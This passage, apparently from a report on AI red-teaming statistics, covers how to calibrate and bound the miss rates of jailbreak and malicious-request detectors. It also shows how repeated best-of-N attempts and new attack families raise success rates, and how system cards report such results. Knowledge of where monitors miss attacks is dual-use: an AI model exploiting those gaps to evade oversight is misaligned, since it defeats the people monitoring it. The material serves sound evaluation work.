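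Frequent recalibration limits the damage from new attack techniques. Suppose new techniques replace 2% of the attack mix each month, and the detector misses them all until the developer recalibrates. A 5% miss rate would rise to 6.9% after one month and 20.8% after nine. At a 5% tolerance, each recalibration needs at least 19 attacks that represent the current mix.

Barber and colleagues describe a method by Gibbs and Candès that continually adjusts, becoming more cautious when errors exceed the target and less cautious when they fall below it. Developers have to identify each error for the method to work, but they may never learn of the attacks their detector misses. If one message in 1,000 is an attack and the detector misses 5% of attacks, reviewers would have to read about 20,000 unflagged messages to find one missed attack.

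### Narrower claims

The developer can also make a narrower claim, for example one that covers only first attempts by testers from a named pool, using techniques known in June, against one version of the system and without access to its scores. A 5% guarantee for those attempts can be true even if someone breaks the system in July with a new technique. To cover new techniques, the developer has to treat each attack family as a single observation, and with six families the lowest possible limit is 14.3%. Even that limit assumes that the next family is exchangeable with the first six, which is not the case if its inventor designed it to defeat a detector calibrated on them.

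## Choosing a procedure and reporting the result

The right calculation, even for a narrow claim, depends mainly on how the developer has already used the attacks. The table assumes 60 attacks and a tolerance of 5%.

| Situation | Method | What the attacks can support | Condition to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished system, nothing fitted to the attacks | Exact binomial bound | After no failures, a failure rate of at most 4.9% with 95% confidence | Attacks are independent, and the developer fixed their number in advance |
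| Detector trained on other data | Split conformal threshold | Third-lowest score: an average miss rate of at most 4.9%. Lowest score: at most 4.9% for this threshold, with 95% confidence | Nobody used the attacks to build the detector or write its prompt |
| Detector trained on these attacks | Leave-one-out scores with the minmax rule | An average miss rate of at most 4.9% | The developer repeats every fitting step without the held-out attack and keeps all 60 detectors in use |
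| Ten candidate systems | Bonferroni correction | If the best has no failures, a failure rate of at most 8.5% with 95% confidence | The count includes every discarded version |
| Attacks chosen as results arrive | Betting (an e-process) | A finding that some sizeable group of inputs is unsafe, with at most a 5% chance of a false finding | The tester bets before each result and draws each attack at random from the chosen group |

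Some evaluations fall under two rows of the table. Suppose a developer trains three detectors on public data, sets each threshold at the lowest of the 60 scores, and keeps the detector with the fewest false alarms. The developer then has to divide δ by three, which raises the bound on the miss rate from 4.9% to 6.6%. None of the table's figures holds if the 60 attacks come from only six families.

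### Planning one evaluation

Suppose a company wants a detector of malicious requests to its coding assistant. It draws 60 testers at random from a large pool and asks each to write one attack without help from the others. Before the testers start, the company writes down who is in the pool, what counts as a malicious request, the 5% tolerance, and whether the guarantee has to cover this particular detector or only the average. It has no other attacks to train on, so it must choose how to divide these 60.

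| Design | Attacks each detector trains on | Threshold | Limit on the average miss rate | 95% bound for the detector in hand | Detectors to train and run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 for training, 30 for calibration | 30 | lowest of 30 | 3.2% | 9.5% | 1 |
| 41 for training, 19 for calibration | 41 | lowest of 19 | 5.0% | 14.6% | 1 |
| Cross-validation, 20 folds | 57 | lowest of 60 | 4.8% | none | 20 |
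| Cross-validation, 60 folds | 59 | third-lowest of 60 | 4.9% | none | 60 |

The even split is a poor choice if the average guarantee is enough. At a 5% tolerance, the threshold is the lowest calibration score whether there are 19 calibration attacks or 30, so the extra 11 only lower the threshold and add false alarms. They would be more useful for training. The even split makes sense when the company needs a guarantee for the specific detector it deploys and can accept a bound of 9.5%.

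Cross-validation with 60 folds trains on nearly twice as many attacks as the even split and allows a higher threshold position. If the detector must be a fine-tuned language model, running 60 of them is impractical, and the company should use the 41/19 split. It can try the designs on public attacks to see which gives the fewest false alarms, but it must choose one before it sees how its own 60 attacks score.

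### Wording the claim

If the company chooses 60 folds, it can publish this sentence: "Averaged over random draws of 60 testers from our June pool, the monitors that this procedure builds miss at most 4.9% of first attempts by another tester drawn from the same pool." A press office will want to shorten this clumsy sentence, but three shorter versions are wrong.

"We are 95% confident that our monitor misses at most 5% of attacks" is a claim about one monitor, whereas the original claim was about an average. The original claim could be true even if an unlucky set of testers produced a much worse monitor. With the even split, the company could say it is 95% confident that its monitor misses at most 9.5% of first attempts from the pool. To claim 5% with the same confidence, it would need 59 attacks that it had not used for training.

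The claim "Our monitor stops 95% of jailbreaks" omits the pool of jailbreaks tested and the fact that the rate applies only to first attempts. If each attempt had an independent 4.9% chance of getting through, an attacker who tried ten times would have about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once.

Suppose a monitor raises an alarm on 95% of attacks and 1% of harmless messages, and one message in 1,000 is an attack. A million messages then produce about 950 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones, so only about 9% of alarms are right. Reporting the 95% figure as "When our monitor raises an alarm, it is right 95% of the time" confuses the share of attacks that raise an alarm with the share of alarms that are attacks.

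### The fixed test and the wider population

Anyone publishing a failure rate should make clear whether it describes the attacks on the list or the population they came from. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) uses the terms "benchmark accuracy" and "generalized accuracy" for the corresponding measures on benchmark questions.

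The failure rate on a given list of prompts and the rate in the wider population need different margins of error. Suppose a system fails half the time on six of 60 prompts and never on the other 54. Running each prompt 100 times puts its failure rate on this list at 5%, give or take about 0.4 percentage points. For the wider population, the margin is about 3.8 points, because another 60 prompts might include three that cause failures, or ten. With only one reply per prompt, the population margin would be about 5.5 points. Extra replies therefore narrow that margin, but only down to a limit set by the number of prompts.

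Keller and colleagues compared 22 language models on three benchmarks. According to NIST's summary, some pairs of models may differ significantly in accuracy on the fixed questions but not on the broader population of questions. The summary also shows that the textbook margin, the standard deviation divided by √n, is valid for the broader population but too wide for the fixed set.

The publication recommends generalized linear mixed models, which estimate an ability for each system and a difficulty for each question. These models give narrower margins of error if their assumptions hold, and they separate variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. That separation could help a red team decide whether to spend its budget on new attacks or on more replies to the old ones. It is less useful when no attack succeeds, because the results then contain no information about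 which attacks are harder to resist. The exact binomial bound does not require that information.

### Comparing attack success rates

Readers usually compare a published rate with another. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that the comparison is meaningful if the two underlying rates are the same kind of quantity, which they call conceptual coherence, and if each test validly measures its rate. They liken violating conceptual coherence to comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another.

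The comparison they examined had reported success rates of 31% for one reply and 89% for the best of 392. When they repeated the experiment with a fixed number of replies, the success rate per reply stayed near 20% for all but the most random sampling settings, while the chance of at least one success in 49 tries rose steadily with randomness. Much of the winning method's apparent strength therefore came from trying many times. Repeating unaltered requests gave a success rate of 83%, close to the 88% that an earlier study had reported for the best of 17 jailbreak methods on the same model. The two studies used different graders, so the five-point gap means little.

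Test prompts can also measure the wrong thing. One widely used set contains ten requests that supposedly break OpenAI's rules on political activity. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break the rules for one request, clearly not break them for two, and be borderline for the other seven. A model that answers all ten might therefore break the rules only once.

Using the same grader for two systems can still give an unfair comparison if it makes different kinds of error on each. In one worked example, both systems fail 50% of the time and the grader is 80% accurate on each, but the expected measured failure rates are 46% and 60% because its errors differ. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators publish the grader's error rates separately for each system and each attack method. They also recommend choosing rates that can support the intended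 comparison and checking that compliance with each prompt would really be a failure.

### What to publish

Kaur proposes a template with 22 fields, filled in once for each model and category of harm. The table condenses most of the template and fills it in for a finished system that withstood 60 attacks, ten from each of six families.

| What to report | Entry |
|---|---|
| Category of harm and threat model | Malware requests from paid testers who see only the model's replies |
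| Procedure and unit of trial | Fixed list; one prompt is one trial |
| Trials, failures, replies per prompt | 60, 0, 1 |
| Correlation within families; effective sample size | At most 0.1, from earlier tests; 32 |
| Exact 95% bound; bound adjusted for families | 4.9%; 7% |
| Chance that a prompt succeeds against a dangerous system and an acceptable one | 5% and 2.5%, both assumed |
| Likelihood ratio, and the ratio required | 0.21 if the attacks were independent; 0.01 |
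| Success of reworded attacks and of new families | Not measured |
| Distance from the inputs expected in deployment | Not measured |

The entries let a reader see quickly that the clean result provides far less evidence than is required when an unsafe release would be 100 times as bad as a delay. Kaur's last field covers whether the failure rate may be too low for any feasible test to certify. If it is, the developer should say so and name the other evidence it relies on.

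Laboratories can publish the counts and the exact bound from data they already hold. Kaur says this is true of every field, but the success rate against a dangerous system, the correlation within families and the distance from deployment usually require extra tests or data. If a laboratory hasn't measured one of these, reporting it as "not measured" is more useful than leaving out the row.

The template has no field for the grader's error rates, the number of versions the developer tried, or the rule for stopping the test, any of which can make a bound false. For a detector, readers also need the false alarm rate, the number of calibration attacks, and the rank of the score used as the threshold. The last two are enough to recompute both kinds of guarantee.

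### What developers disclose

Kaur reviewed nine model reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published between 2023 and 2025. Only one result in them included exact counts of both failures and trials, and none included the information on correlation needed to interpret it. Kaur doesn't identify the result, but the Claude 2 count of four prompts in 328 fits the description. Kaur calls the review preliminary, and it predates the current system cards.

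Those cards report more uncertainty, though not always in a form readers can use. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 gives a harmless response rate of 94.67% (± 0.73%) on clearly harmful requests through its API, and 96.34% (± 0.16%) for Claude Opus 5. The table doesn't give the number of prompts. If the margins are ordinary 95% intervals for independent replies, the first implies about 3,600 replies and the second about 53,000. Readers can't tell whether Opus 5's result comes from about 15 times as many replies or the margins mean something else.

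Perfect scores in the card have no margin of error, and an exact bound would help most there. In long conversations testing child safety, Fable 5.1 responded appropriately 100% of the time on Anthropic's consumer site. Through the programming interface, it scored 84% (± 6%) on the same test, and that margin implies about 140 conversations. If the perfect score came from the same number of conversations, the failure rate could still be as high as 2.1% at 95% confidence.

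Even that bound assumes independent conversations. Anthropic's new test of influence operations generates ten conversations from each of 16 scenarios. For a model that handled all 160 well, the bound would be 1.9% if the developer assumed the conversations were independent, but 17% if the developer assumed nothing about how similar the conversations within a scenario are.

The card is most informative about some outside tests. The security firm Gray Swan ran an automated attacker on 100 harmful and 100 dual-use queries, and obtained useful information for none of the harmful ones and two of the dual-use ones. Assuming the queries are independent, a reader can calculate upper bounds of 3.0% and 6.2% on the attacker's success rate for similar harmful and dual-use queries. The result for Anthropic's own misuse classifiers is harder to use, because the card says that they "fully saturate" a test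 of how many harmful examples they catch, but the accompanying text doesn't say how many examples there were. The upper bound on the miss rate would be 4.9% if they caught all of 60 examples, and 0.05% if they caught all of 6,000.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives 95% confidence intervals for its fixed set of jailbreak prompts. It also states the number of attempts in an outside test of hidden instructions, in which attacks succeeded within 15 attempts an estimated 8.5% of the time, compared with 27.0% for the previous model. These two rates can be compared because both models faced the same 1,810 attacks with the same number of attempts. The jailbreak prompts are less suitable for comparing models. OpenAI had attacker models write them to defeat its earlier systems, so lower scores for those systems are expected, according to the card. Half of the prompts came from an attacker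 that was not used to generate Astra's training data, which makes Astra's score more credible.

Astra never attacked the decoy targets planted in a difficult hacking test. In the card, OpenAI warns that this doesn't establish that the model would respect every boundary in real settings, because the test had two planted services and its tasks were unusually difficult.

Developers sometimes compare a score with a stated safety threshold without reporting the uncertainty. OpenAI tests whether its models can correct errors in biological laboratory procedures, and treats 36.4%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, as an indicative threshold. Astra scored 48.4% on 156 questions, three about each of 52 procedures. If the questions were independent, the 95% interval would run from roughly 41% to 56%, clearly above the threshold. If the three answers about each procedure were always all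 right or all wrong, it would run from roughly 35% to 62%, which includes the threshold. OpenAI treated the threshold as crossed, which is the cautious reading. The interval would matter much more for a score just below a threshold, because the model's true score could be above it.

Official guidance doesn't yet settle how to report such results. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), from a ten-member international network of government AI institutes, covers automated tests that outside evaluators run on models. It excludes red-team testing and the interpretation of results, but says the network may address such areas later. It tells evaluators to check automatic graders against human verdicts on a representative sample, which would supply the error rates missing from Kaur's template.
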